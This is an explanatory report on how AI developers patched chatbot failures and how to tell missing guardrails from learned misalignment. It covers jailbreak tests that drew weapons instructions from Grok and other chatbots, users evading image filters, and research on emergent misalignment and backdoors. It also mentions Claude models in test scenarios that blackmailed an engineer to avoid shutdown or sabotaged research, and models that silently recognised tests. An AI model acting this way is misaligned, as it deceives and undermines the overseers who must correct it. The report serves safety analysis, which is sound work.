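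| Remedy | Typical time | What it reaches | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling a function | Minutes to hours | Every failure of that function | Harmless uses stop too |
| Deleting posts | Minutes to hours | Copies on the developer's own platform | Evidence disappears |
| Editing the system prompt | Minutes | The product that uses that prompt | Unrelated answers may change |
| Keyword blocks | Days | Messages containing listed words | Many false positives |
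| Trained classifier | Weeks | Requests resembling its training examples | Some false positives |
| Returning to an earlier model | About a day | Every fault the update introduced | Improvements disappear, old faults return |
| Retraining | Weeks to months | The model itself | New faults may appear |

Most of the quick fixes are shallow. Deleting posts doesn't change the chatbot, and copies elsewhere can cause problems later, as when Grok 4 took its surname from a meme. Disabling a function reliably stops the failure, but only for as long as the developer can do without that function.

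Returning to an earlier model is fast and thorough, which is why it worked well for OpenAI in April 2025. But it only works if an earlier model lacks the fault. Microsoft had no better version of Tay to restore, and a company that finds a weakness in every model it has released cannot use this fix either.

How widely a fix applies matters as much as how quickly the developer makes it. The version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses runs without the prompts that steer the public bot, so editing those prompts doesn't change the products other companies have built on the model. A classifier that runs only in the developer's own service has the same limit. Retraining changes the model for everyone who uses the new version, but anyone who has already downloaded the old one can keep it.

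### Grok 3 and the death penalty

In February 2025, the week xAI released Grok 3, users asked it who in the United States deserved the death penalty, and it listed Donald Trump first. The Decoder's *X chatbot Grok 3 rebels against Musk and Trump* (2025) reports that an xAI employee verified the behavior. The company then added a system prompt instruction that kept Grok from commenting on death penalty cases, and promised a permanent fix once it had found the root cause of what it called a "really terrible and bad failure".

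The instruction makes Grok most likely to refuse, but it doesn't change whatever led it to choose a living person for execution. Grok may have tended to answer any question that demanded a name, or it may have learned hostility to Trump from its training text. The first cause would also lead it to name somebody if a user asked which living scientist was the biggest fraud, while the second would lead it to bring up Trump on other subjects.

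Grok's other answers that week fit the second explanation somewhat better. According to The Decoder, it named Trump, Musk and Putin as threats to the United States, and called Musk the biggest spreader of misinformation. But its answers varied with the wording of the question and by chance, and users could also find it defending Trump and Musk. Calling a politician a threat is also a common opinion, and much less alarming than saying he should be executed. Whatever the cause, the new instruction would not have changed any of these answers.

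The fix was probably also too broad. If Grok really avoided all death penalty cases, a law student who asked about an actual death sentence would have got no answer, even though the student hadn't asked Grok to condemn anyone.

xAI was right to make the edit. It took little time and stopped an answer that might have encouraged someone violent. The danger is that once the screenshots stop, the permanent repair becomes less urgent. Five months later, Musk was complaining that hours of work on the system prompt had not produced the Grok he wanted. A prompt edit is also as easy to undo as to make.

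### Learning from a few failures

A trained classifier can cover more wordings than an instruction about one question, but it needs examples, and the developer may have only a handful right after a launch. *Rapid Response* (Peng and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to block jailbreaks using only a few examples. It argued that because nobody had built a model that resists every jailbreak, developers should also practice blocking new ones quickly after seeing them.

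The method begins when the developer notices a successful jailbreak. Another language model then writes many variations on it, a step the researchers call proliferation. The developer trains a classifier on these variations, and on harmless messages so that it doesn't learn to block everything, then uses it to screen messages before they reach the chatbot. The next user who tries something similar should get a refusal.

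Peng and colleagues compared five defenses that used proliferation. The best was a classifier that checks the user's message. After seeing one example of each type of jailbreak, it cut the success rate of further jailbreaks of those types more than 240-fold. On a second set, which differed more from the examples, it cut the rate more than 15-fold.

If both sets of jailbreaks originally worked 48 percent of the time, those two numbers mean that after the patch the familiar ones would work about once in 500 attempts and the less familiar ones about once in 31. A developer who tested only the familiar kind would think the problem was almost gone.

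The method also depends on the developer seeing the failure. Someone who obtains dangerous instructions in a private conversation has good reason not to post a screenshot, so the developer must find the conversation through its own monitoring. Even if it does, the first person to use a new jailbreak has already received an answer.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which several of the same researchers helped develop, appeared in early 2025. They are also trained on machine-written examples, but these are generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, so the developer doesn't have to wait for a failure. If a new kind of harm comes up, the developer can revise the list and retrain the classifier. The classifier that Anthropic trained for Fable 5 in June 2026, after Amazon's report, was closer to the original idea because it targeted one observed technique.

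### What xAI put in place in August 2025

In its Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) lists three safeguards against deliberate misuse of Grok: training the model to decline harmful requests, instructing it to do so in the system prompt, and applying classifiers to users' messages or the model's answers. The first two enforce xAI's basic policy of refusing openly criminal requests.

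xAI has additional safeguards against helping users with biological and chemical weapons. With outside experts, it identified five steps on which its models should not give detailed help: planning, getting around controls on supplies, obtaining materials, understanding what makes a pathogen dangerous, and laboratory methods. AI filters check conversations for these subjects and return a short refusal. These filters should work better than the keyword blocks of July because they can respond to what a conversation is about.

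The other categories have less protection. xAI considered nuclear misuse an acceptable risk because governments control the materials. For cyberattacks, it relied on its basic refusal policy because outside tests had found its models weaker than a human professional. The cyberattack judgment needs regular revision, as xAI acknowledged, because models have improved very quickly at hacking.

xAI reported near-zero answer rates in Grok 4's model card, but the rate was 14 percent on AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks that take several steps.

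The main weakness of these figures, and of the framework's limit of one answer in 20 restricted questions, is that they are averages over fixed lists of questions. An attacker needs only one wording that works and can then reuse it. To find out whether the safeguards would stop an attacker, xAI would have to let skilled testers attack the finished product and change their approach after each refusal. The model card doesn't describe such a test. Grok 4 stopped answering a plain question about making a nerve agent only after the card was published.

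xAI soon exceeded a limit of its own. The framework allows the company to release a model only if it lies less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The following week, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a rate of 71.9 percent. It explained that it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant. That may be a sensible distinction, but the framework doesn't contain it.

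xAI published the framework six weeks after Grok praised Hitler, but it sets no limit on hateful output. Its most serious category starts at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The framework presents Grok's public activity on X as a safety measure because xAI can monitor the replies and respond quickly. Public replies made the July failure easy to notice, but they also exposed users on X to it. A developer that relies on this method leaves part of its testing to the public.

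### LBC tries Grok again

The British radio station LBC informally tested the new filters in January 2026 by asking Grok about chemical and biological weapons. Henrys, in *Grok instructs users how to make chemical weapons*, reports that it gave instructions for several of them in less than five minutes. LBC tried the same thing with other popular chatbots, but their guardrails blocked the requests.

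Grok flagged some details as restricted, cited biosecurity regulations and steered the conversation towards safer subjects, but LBC found it easy to get past these objections. The guardrails of August 2025 therefore sometimes worked, but journalists could bypass them with a few minutes of effort, on the subjects for which xAI had built its most specific filters.

The experts who looked at the results disagreed about how much the answers would help an attacker. James Milnes, a former weapons specialist at the British defense ministry and NATO, said most of the knowledge had been public for years and the main obstacles are still intent, materials and practical skill. Alexander Ghionis, who studies AI and chemical weapons at the University of Sussex, thought a fluent answer makes a difficult project seem more feasible than it is.

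Lennie Phillips, who works at the British defense think tank RUSI and once investigated chemical attacks in Syria, was more worried. He told Henrys that Grok's answers "take away the mystery of lab work" and include information about what gets people caught. He concluded that the answers would increase the number of potential attackers and make them harder to detect.

Milnes is right about the obstacles. In the mid-2025 laboratory trial, nearly all the novices failed, with or without AI. But such trials measure whether people complete technical tasks, not whether they avoid police attention, which was half of Phillips's concern. Advice on avoiding the police requires no laboratory skill to follow, and it seems to fall under one of the five steps that xAI had promised to restrict. Experts also confirmed to LBC that Grok's guidance on making one of the toxins could cause serious harm, including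 accidental poisoning of the person following it.

The British government said that it had raised the findings with xAI and that the company "cannot go unchecked". In LBC's *Top terror expert warns 'we can't underestimate' impact of AI on terrorism*, Jonathan Hall, the independent reviewer of Britain's terrorism laws, predicted that governments would eventually regulate how chatbots approach users' questions. xAI sent LBC an automated email reading "Legacy Media Lies".

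### Four chatbots in less than half a day

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the problem was not limited to Grok, although LBC's result might suggest it was. GAO tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in May 2026, and its investigators needed less than half a day to get detailed plans for deadly bombings and attacks on the power grid, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). All four chatbots refused at first, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), which covered the results when GAO published them that November.

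The exercise was small, with four covert tests across two scenarios, according to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026). The tests show that the guardrails of all four chatbots could fail, but they don't give a failure rate or show which chatbot is safest. GAO judged the plans viable without carrying them out. The work also took professional investigators half a day, whereas LBC took five minutes and Grok 4 answered plain questions in July 2025.

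The companies replied that GAO had tested older versions of their systems and that they had strengthened the protections since then, according to Faisal (2026), in *BBC Investigation*. This is probably true, but almost any outside test will describe older versions by the time it is published, because developers release new models every few months and GAO took six months to publish. The results published in November could show that the guardrails had failed in May, but somebody would have to repeat the test to find out whether the new ones were better.

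### The BBC comes back

In April 2026, the BBC used jailbreaks that were already public to get detailed instructions for an explosive device from versions of Grok and Gemini. When it tried the same techniques four months later, most of the models it tested refused, so the patches had worked, at least for these requests.

In October, researchers at FAR.AI, the nonprofit that had published a ranking of guardrails in July, tried similar public techniques. Many models, including versions of Grok and Gemini, again gave them detailed information about making a bomb, Faisal reports. The August repairs may never have covered much more than the requests that prompted them. The result doesn't show that the repairs had stopped working, because the techniques were not necessarily identical to the earlier ones.

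*Rapid Response* would lead one to expect this pattern, because its classifier worked far better against jailbreaks like those it had seen than against less familiar ones. But a prompt edit or additional refusal training could produce the same pattern, and the companies have not said what they changed. Repeating the request that exposed a failure is a weak test of the fix, and new requests on the same subject are a better one.

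Unlike the reports from 2025, the investigation also provides evidence that a chatbot's instructions can work. Licensed specialists built a device from them and detonated it at a controlled site. Gareth Collett, a former head of bomb disposal in the British army, called the instructions credible, according to *BBC safety probe finds AI chatbots give bomb-making instructions* (2026). A specialist can correct a mistake or fill in a missing step without noticing, so the demonstration doesn't show how well an amateur would have done.

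Google told the BBC that the model tested in April was no longer available and that its latest updates block known jailbreaking methods. Google's statement is compatible with FAR.AI's results if those updates came after October. xAI did not reply. Edward Yee of FAR.AI said that his team's work had improved the safeguards of most leading models, but that safeguards were not improving as fast as the models' abilities. FAR.AI's business is testing guardrails, so it has some interest in concluding that they need more testing. Its July ranking was less negative, since some developers' guardrails had held, although others had not.

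These differences suggest that whether a fix lasts depends partly on how much a developer is willing to spend and how many harmless requests it is willing to block. GAO noted in an earlier overview that no AI system can be fully secured, but far fewer people can carry out an attack that takes experts two days than one that takes a reporter five minutes.

### Did restricting Grok's image editing reduce abuse?

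xAI's restrictions on image editing offer a chance to look at a repair from the other side, by counting what users actually got. After people had used Grok to undress others in photographs, X limited image generation on the platform to paying users in January 2026. It soon added a block on editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, measured how often Grok still produced sexualized images of real people from 19 February to 27 March. They collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok at random times of day and selected those in which it had produced an image. A model that can interpret pictures flagged 2,643 of the 50,041 usable conversations as containing sexualized images of real people that a user had requested. A person then checked every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526,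 or 3.05 percent of the usable conversations. Excluding 57 in which users seemed to be asking for pictures of themselves lowers the figure to 2.94 percent.

The abuse continued throughout the five weeks, so the restrictions had not ended it. It appeared in a low single-digit percentage of sampled conversations on most days, and in slightly more than 6 percent on one. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable measurement from before January, so they can't tell whether the restrictions reduced the abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate had estimated that Grok produced millions of sexualized images in the weeks after the feature's release, but a total number of images can't be compared with a percentage of sampled conversations.

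The 3 percent also doesn't measure how often the guardrails failed, because the researchers looked only at conversations in which Grok produced an image, which leaves out requests it refused outright. If Grok had refused 99 of every 100 abusive requests, the study could still have found the same percentage. The researchers excluded 1,436 conversations because the images were no longer available, perhaps because X had removed them. If all of these had been abusive, the share would have been about 5.8 percent.

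The restrictions may have missed some types of request. Replacing someone's clothes with swimwear, the example X used when it announced its block, appeared in only 5.2 percent of the confirmed cases, whereas other sexualized changes of outfit appeared in more than half. Users may have switched from the forbidden edit to others with the same effect, but without figures from December nobody can tell whether swimwear edits were ever more common. The paper also cites an audit by Lefkowitz, who examined 43 incidents and found users substituting other terms to evade the safeguards. Lefkowitz argued that limiting the feature to paying users had made money from it without dealing with the risk.

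Suspending the most active users would have been an easier remedy. Of the 839 users behind the confirmed cases, the top nine accounted for 20.3 percent, or about 310 cases. Suspending them would not have repaired the model, and some would have opened new accounts, but it takes minutes and doesn't inconvenience anyone using the feature properly. The 170 who made more than one such request accounted for over half of all cases, so even a rule that acted only on the second offense might have made a noticeable difference.

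### What must developers report?

Developers decided what to disclose about most of the failures in this history. Microsoft never said what it had changed after Bing suggested a Nazi salute, while OpenAI published a long account of the update that made its chatbot flatter users. New laws require reports of some incidents, but define them mainly by their physical consequences.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

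- tampering with or stealing a model's files, if this leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test and in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. It must also arise in one of several specified ways, such as expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon.

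Hateful output is not on the list, so Grok's posts of July 2025 would not have required a report. Neither would the instructions that LBC and the BBC obtained, because nobody was hurt. The definition apparently would not cover an ordinary bomb built from a chatbot's instructions even if it killed ten people, because that would be too few deaths and the wrong kind of weapon.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report incidents, a shorter deadline than California's. Because the legislature amended the act to follow California's approach closely, it will bring faster reports of the same rare events, but it won't bring reports of antisemitic replies.

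The EU's AI Act has a wider definition. Companies whose general-purpose models pose a systemic risk must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly causes even one death or serious harm to someone's health, so the hypothetical bombing would count. An incident also counts if it infringes EU legal obligations meant to protect fundamental rights, and the act's accompanying code of practice, whose safety chapter xAI has signed, allows 15 days for a first report of such an infringement.

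Hateful output might qualify only under the clause on fundamental rights. The act's definition doesn't mention hate speech, and an offensive reply doesn't automatically break a legal obligation. The case would be stronger for a chatbot that abused Jewish users on a large platform for a day than for one that produced a slur in a private conversation. Until the AI Office or a court decides such a case, a developer could plausibly argue either way. The Commission has instead pursued Grok under the Digital Services Act, where it can act without an incident report.

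## How can a missing guardrail be told from a deeper alignment failure?

A developer can stop a harmful answer without knowing what caused it. To keep similar answers from coming back, it has to know whether a guardrail was missing or the model had learned something harmful. Five questions help:

1. Did a user request the harmful output, or did the chatbot volunteer it?
2. Does it stop when the developer removes the suspected prompt or code, and return when the developer puts it back?
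3. Does it spread to unrelated subjects?
4. Does it reappear in new forms after a patch?
5. Do the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, show a general harmful persona?

Any of these tests can mislead, so it helps to know their results on models whose faults researchers created or could study internally.

### Faults made in the laboratory

The best-known alignment failure produced in an experiment comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. On subjects unrelated to programming, the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20 percent of the model's answers to open questions were misaligned,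 and 65 percent when the questions resembled coding tasks.

In the control groups, models trained on secure code didn't become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. This suggests that the misaligned models learned a malicious character along with the flawed code, since someone who hands over such code without a warning, unlike someone who writes it for a lesson, is probably malicious. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which summarizes the experiment, adds that the misalignment was most pronounced in GPT-4o and one open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

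Several of the same researchers then produced a Hitler persona from harmless facts, in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). They trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 personal questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as its favorite composer. Screening the training data for hate speech would not have caught these answers. Each of the 90 questions included an instruction to answer in the same unusual format. Dubiński and colleagues report that when they later asked such a model its name in that format, it said Hitler 31 percent of the time, and 11 percent of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Without the format, it introduced itself as ChatGPT and behaved normally.

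A thin guardrail is a different fault. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that refusal training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. They gave 330 harmful requests to two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, before and after safety training. The trained Llama began 96.1 percent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base Llama, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers started each of its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", that figure fell to 2.1 percent. For the base Gemma, it fell from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. A base model continues the text it is given, and text that opens with an apology rarely goes on to give the requested instructions.

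Refusal training can therefore succeed by teaching a model little more than an opening phrase. To test for this, Qi and colleagues compared trained and untrained models word by word on a set of harmful answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two models' next-word probabilities differ, was large for the first few words and small afterwards. If an answer had already begun harmfully, the trained models were more likely than not to continue it. Their training hadn't included answers that start to comply and then refuse, because people don't normally write them. Adding such examples made refusals more robust.

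Shallow refusals are also easy to lose. Six small steps of further training on harmful examples raised the trained Llama's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. These models are old, but *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper from October, still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. Shallowness may also help explain Larsen's finding that a model can refuse a request in one run and comply in the next, since a chance difference in the first words can determine the rest of the answer.

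OpenAI researchers compared the two faults almost directly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o that the company had never trained to refuse and had rewarded for answering everything. Its misalignment score was only 7 percent on 44 questions designed to bring out malice, and that came from a few narrow areas. After the researchers trained it on 6,000 examples of bad advice, it became broadly misaligned, about as badly as the ordinary GPT-4o did after the same training. So the lack of refusal training did not make the model malicious in general, and refusal training did not protect the ordinary GPT-4o. The two faults are not fully separate, though. When the researchers rewarded bad answers through reinforcement learning instead of supplying examples, a reasoning model without refusal training became more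 misaligned than the ordinary version.

### Did anyone ask for it?

If a chatbot answers an undisguised request for a weapon, the simplest explanation is a missing guardrail. Harmful output that the user didn't ask for is more suggestive of a deeper alignment failure. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, and when a user who needed money asked for ten quick ideas, the model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The ordinary GPT-4o suggested freelance work.

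The test gives a false alarm when the observer can't see the request. In May 2025, Grok's remarks about South Africa seemed unprompted to a user who had asked about baseball, but by xAI's account an employee's instruction had in effect requested them. An earlier post in the thread or a fetched web page can also prompt such remarks. The tester therefore needs the model's full input, not just the part shown in a screenshot.

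Questions also differ in how strongly they invite a bad answer. Wang and colleagues' set ranges from a user who is bored to one who asks what the model would do as ruler of the world. Grok named Hitler when asked which 20th-century figure could "deal with this problem". That question invited a bad answer more strongly than either of those, though it didn't ask for praise of Hitler. If other chatbots are asked the same question and none gives a bad answer, the question alone can't explain Grok's answer.

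Harmful answers to harmful requests don't rule out a deeper alignment failure, because a model with harmful dispositions would presumably give them too. The anonymous tester who got weapons instructions from Grok 4 was looking for forbidden answers. Finding out whether the model also volunteered harm would have required asking it a few hundred ordinary questions about topics like cooking and travel.

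### Does it stop without the prompt and return with it?

Removing the suspected instruction is the most direct test, and xAI said it used this method to find the three lines it blamed for Grok's posts. Putting the instruction back is just as important, because the failure may have stopped for another reason. After a scandal, a developer usually changes several things within hours, and users move on to other questions. If the failure returns when the instruction is restored, coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

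A test that varies only the prompt can give a clear result and still identify only half of the cause. In a hypothetical example, a developer replays the same 1,000 posts through four combinations of model and prompt. The old model gives one hateful reply with the old prompt and two with the new one. The new model gives three with the old prompt and 60 with the new one. A developer who tested only the new model would see that restoring the old prompt removes most of the hateful replies, and might conclude that the model was fine. But restoring the old model would have worked just as well, because the failure came from combining the new model with the new prompt.

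Dubiński and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with almost the same wording that xAI blamed. One of their system prompts told the model that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and that it should understand and reflect the tone of the post. They tested three versions of GPT-4.1 with this prompt. The original model and a version trained on secure code gave no misaligned answers, but the prompt produced especially high rates of misalignment in models trained on insecure code. Those models had been trained with an instruction to be malicious, a technique called inoculation prompting, which is meant to let a model attribute the bad examples to the instruction instead of changing its character. The technique worked when the models had no system prompt, but even a system prompt telling them to be a direct, honest assistant brought out misaligned answers.

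This is the best available evidence on whether xAI's explanation could be complete. In a sound model, two of the three lines did no harm. However, the researchers asked ordinary questions, while the Grok bot was reading threads full of neo-Nazi posts. An instruction to reflect the tone of a post can't do much damage if the post isn't hateful. The result makes a learned fault in Grok more plausible but doesn't establish one, because nobody has published the same test with the threads of 8 July.

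Grok 4 is a weaker comparison. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces the model's system prompt, which kept the line permitting politically incorrect claims. No outbreak like the one on 8 July is known to have followed, which suggests the line was not enough to cause one on its own. But the prompt also added a safeguard telling Grok to reject any of its inappropriate earlier posts that turned up in its search results.

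The Hitler persona shows how this test can fail completely. The persona appears when the model is told to use the unusual answer format, disappears when that instruction is removed, and returns when it is restored. A developer would blame the formatting instruction and delete it, although the fault is in what the model learned. Removing and restoring an instruction identifies what triggers the behavior, which may not be its source. To find the source, a developer can try the same instruction on a model with different training.

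### Does it spread to unrelated subjects?

Broad misbehavior after narrow training is the main sign of emergent misalignment, and training on insecure code isn't the only way to cause it. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including law, careers and mathematics, and every dataset produced broad misalignment. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice, which is a problem for developers because reviewers are more likely to miss subtle errors.

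How far a trait spreads turns out to be fairly regular. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five open models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject and then measured the same trait on others. If p is the share of answers on the trained subject that show the trait, and q is the share on another subject, then approximately

Φ⁻¹(q) = α + βΦ⁻¹(p)

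Here Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes 1 and 98 percent becomes about 2. The constants α and β depend on the pair of subjects but were roughly the same for most of the models. If α were −1 and β were 0.5, a model that gave unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe advice on the other subject about 16 percent of the time. If it gave unsafe medical advice 98 percent of the time, the rate on the other subject would rise to about 50 percent.

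For flattery, q was roughly equal to p. A model that learned to flatter users who asked about law flattered those who asked about sports about as often. Mukherjee and colleagues could also predict flattery much better than unsafe advice in a model they had left out of the calculation. If this applies to large commercial models, it helps explain why GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 appeared in all sorts of conversations, and the breadth of the problem is weak evidence of how much of the training was at fault.

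Bad behavior that appears across unrelated topics suggests a fault learned in training only if no instruction is causing it. Grok's remarks about South Africa appeared under all sorts of posts because of a few lines in its instructions. Researchers therefore need to remove suspect instructions before they measure how widely the behavior appears.

The questions in this test should also be harmless. Grok 4 gave dangerous instructions on a broad range of subjects, but the tester had asked for each one. A model without effective refusal training would also have given them.

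A learned fault can also be so narrow that an ordinary test misses it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned, and when a user asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry, 4.3 percent were. These answers went well beyond bad recipes. A tester who didn't know about the fish recipes would have no reason to bring up fishing.

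For Grok, the main evidence against a learned fault is that the private version was reportedly behaving normally while the public bot praised Hitler. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) gives a reason to treat that evidence with caution. The researchers trained models to misbehave while playing a character and measured how far the behavior stayed with that character. For a character called Competitor, one kind of cheating scored 34.6 points higher on narrowness than it would have if it had spread fully to the default assistant. The gap shrank to 2.0 points when the researchers first trained the character to respond more like the default assistant. If xAI trained the public bot's persona on separate examples, a learned fault could have stayed with that persona. But xAI has not said that it did, and it described the model and the bot's instructions as separate.

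### Does it come back in another form?

A patch that treats a symptom may leave its cause in place. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this at Anthropic. In fictional scenarios, earlier Claude models working as agents had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown, or sabotaged someone's research. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but the rate of misbehavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the training examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much material it fell to about 1 percent.

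Training on cases that resembled the test lowered that figure but did not improve the model's results in separate audits of other situations, so a developer that looked only at the figure would wrongly consider the problem solved. Training on conversations in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas did improve the audit results, and it brought the rate in the original scenarios just as low with one twenty-eighth of the text. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test cases is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. More generally, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that, in Anthropic's experience, alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

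In experiments on emergent misalignment, retraining on good examples removed most misaligned answers but not all. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned from insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. Dubiński and colleagues later trained similar models on 10,000 examples of good behavior, but 0.41 percent of answers were still misaligned when a system prompt asked for the answer in the form of code. That was about ten times the rate without the prompt. It would matter for a chatbot with a million users a day, and the standard test would have shown almost nothing.

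A failure that returns can still be an ordinary guardrail gap. When FAR.AI got bomb-making information from chatbots after the BBC's tests, the testers had again asked for it and the content was the same, so too narrow a patch explains the result. The return would suggest a learned fault if the harm had changed, for example if a chatbot patched against antisemitic replies began expressing contempt for disabled people unprompted.

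Several failures from one company may also be unrelated inside the model. Fontana and colleagues mention Grok's antisemitic output and its sexualized images together, as risks of a chatbot that operates in public. But the images came from a different function, and users had requested them. Weak testing at xAI would explain both failures more easily than a trait the model had learned.

It is mildly reassuring when a fault does not return. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested six systems with a user who thought that history judges the Nazis too harshly. Grok called Nazism evil at every turn, as firmly as GPT and Claude did. But a direct moral question is an easy test, and Grok had also done well on ADL's survey questions but badly on its document summaries. The 2026 paper also tested a later version of Grok, so its result can't show what the July 2025 model had learned.

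### What do the model's activations show?

Examining a model's internal activations could settle cases that its behavior alone cannot. Researchers can treat the activations at each step as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions correspond to recognizable traits.

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) found such directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). The method is simple enough that other researchers have reused it, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes the steps. The researchers give the model a system prompt that encourages a trait, then one that encourages ordinary helpfulness, and another model judges which answers show the trait. They then subtract one average from the other:

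persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that adding the vector to the activations strengthened the trait and subtracting it suppressed the trait, as expected if the vector captures the trait. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that how far training moved a model along a vector correlated strongly with how much of the trait the model then showed. The researchers therefore proposed measuring training data against the vectors to flag suspicious sets before training.

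Wang and colleagues searched for traits rather than choosing them beforehand. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into separate features, in this case 2.1 million. They compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad examples, picked the 1,000 features that had become more active, and turned each one up and down. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the models trained on bad examples.

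In this study the feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. When 5 percent of the training examples were bad, the feature was already noticeably more active, even though the behavioral tests still showed no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad examples reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code.

The researchers acknowledge that the conditions were favorable. They already knew which misbehavior to look for, it was easy to provoke, and only a short period of training separated the two models they compared. A developer investigating a new release may have to account for months of training and look for a fault that nobody has described.

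The test can also give a false alarm, because a feature that is active on quotations from villains will be active whenever they appear in the model's input. If xAI had examined the activations of a well-aligned Grok while it processed a neo-Nazi thread, it might have found the toxic persona feature active. The measurement is evidence of the model's own tendencies only if the input is harmless.

Failing to find an evil persona is also weak evidence against a deeper alignment failure, because a learned fault can be more specific. Gutman and Gilead found that GPT-4 Turbo gave characters with Jewish names colder and more privileged biographies, which doesn't require a generally evil persona. GPT-4o's flattery would presumably appear along the sycophancy direction, not the evil one. Researchers have to search for the particular trait or use a method that doesn't need a list of traits.

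One such method translates activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in ordinary language and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A more accurate reconstruction means that the description contains more information about the activation. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes recognized a test without saying so, which weakens the evidence from all the behavioral tests. The descriptions can be wrong, so the researchers confirmed their findings by independent methods.

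Reading a model's written reasoning used to be an alternative, but Lindsey expects it to become less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also describes a growing need for forensic investigations of unwanted behavior, which often depend on knowing what the model was "thinking" or which part of the context drove its decision. Developers of commercial chatbots don't usually let outsiders examine their models' internals, so for now this test depends on the companies running it or granting access.

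### The tests applied to five cases

| Case | Volunteered? | Stops and returns with a prompt or code? | Unrelated subjects? | New forms after a patch? | Harmful persona inside? | Most likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Partly | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Both, if it learned from users |
| Grok, July 2025 | Partly | Yes, according to xAI | Little sign of it | Possibly, in Grok 4's surname | Unknown | Guardrail gap, perhaps with a learned fault |
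| Grok 4's dangerous instructions, July 2025 | No | Unknown | No sign of it | The same kind of harm, in January 2026 | Unknown | Guardrail gap |
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Yes | Stopped with the older model | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Alignment failure |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | No | Unknown | No sign of it | No serious case known | Unknown | Guardrail gap |

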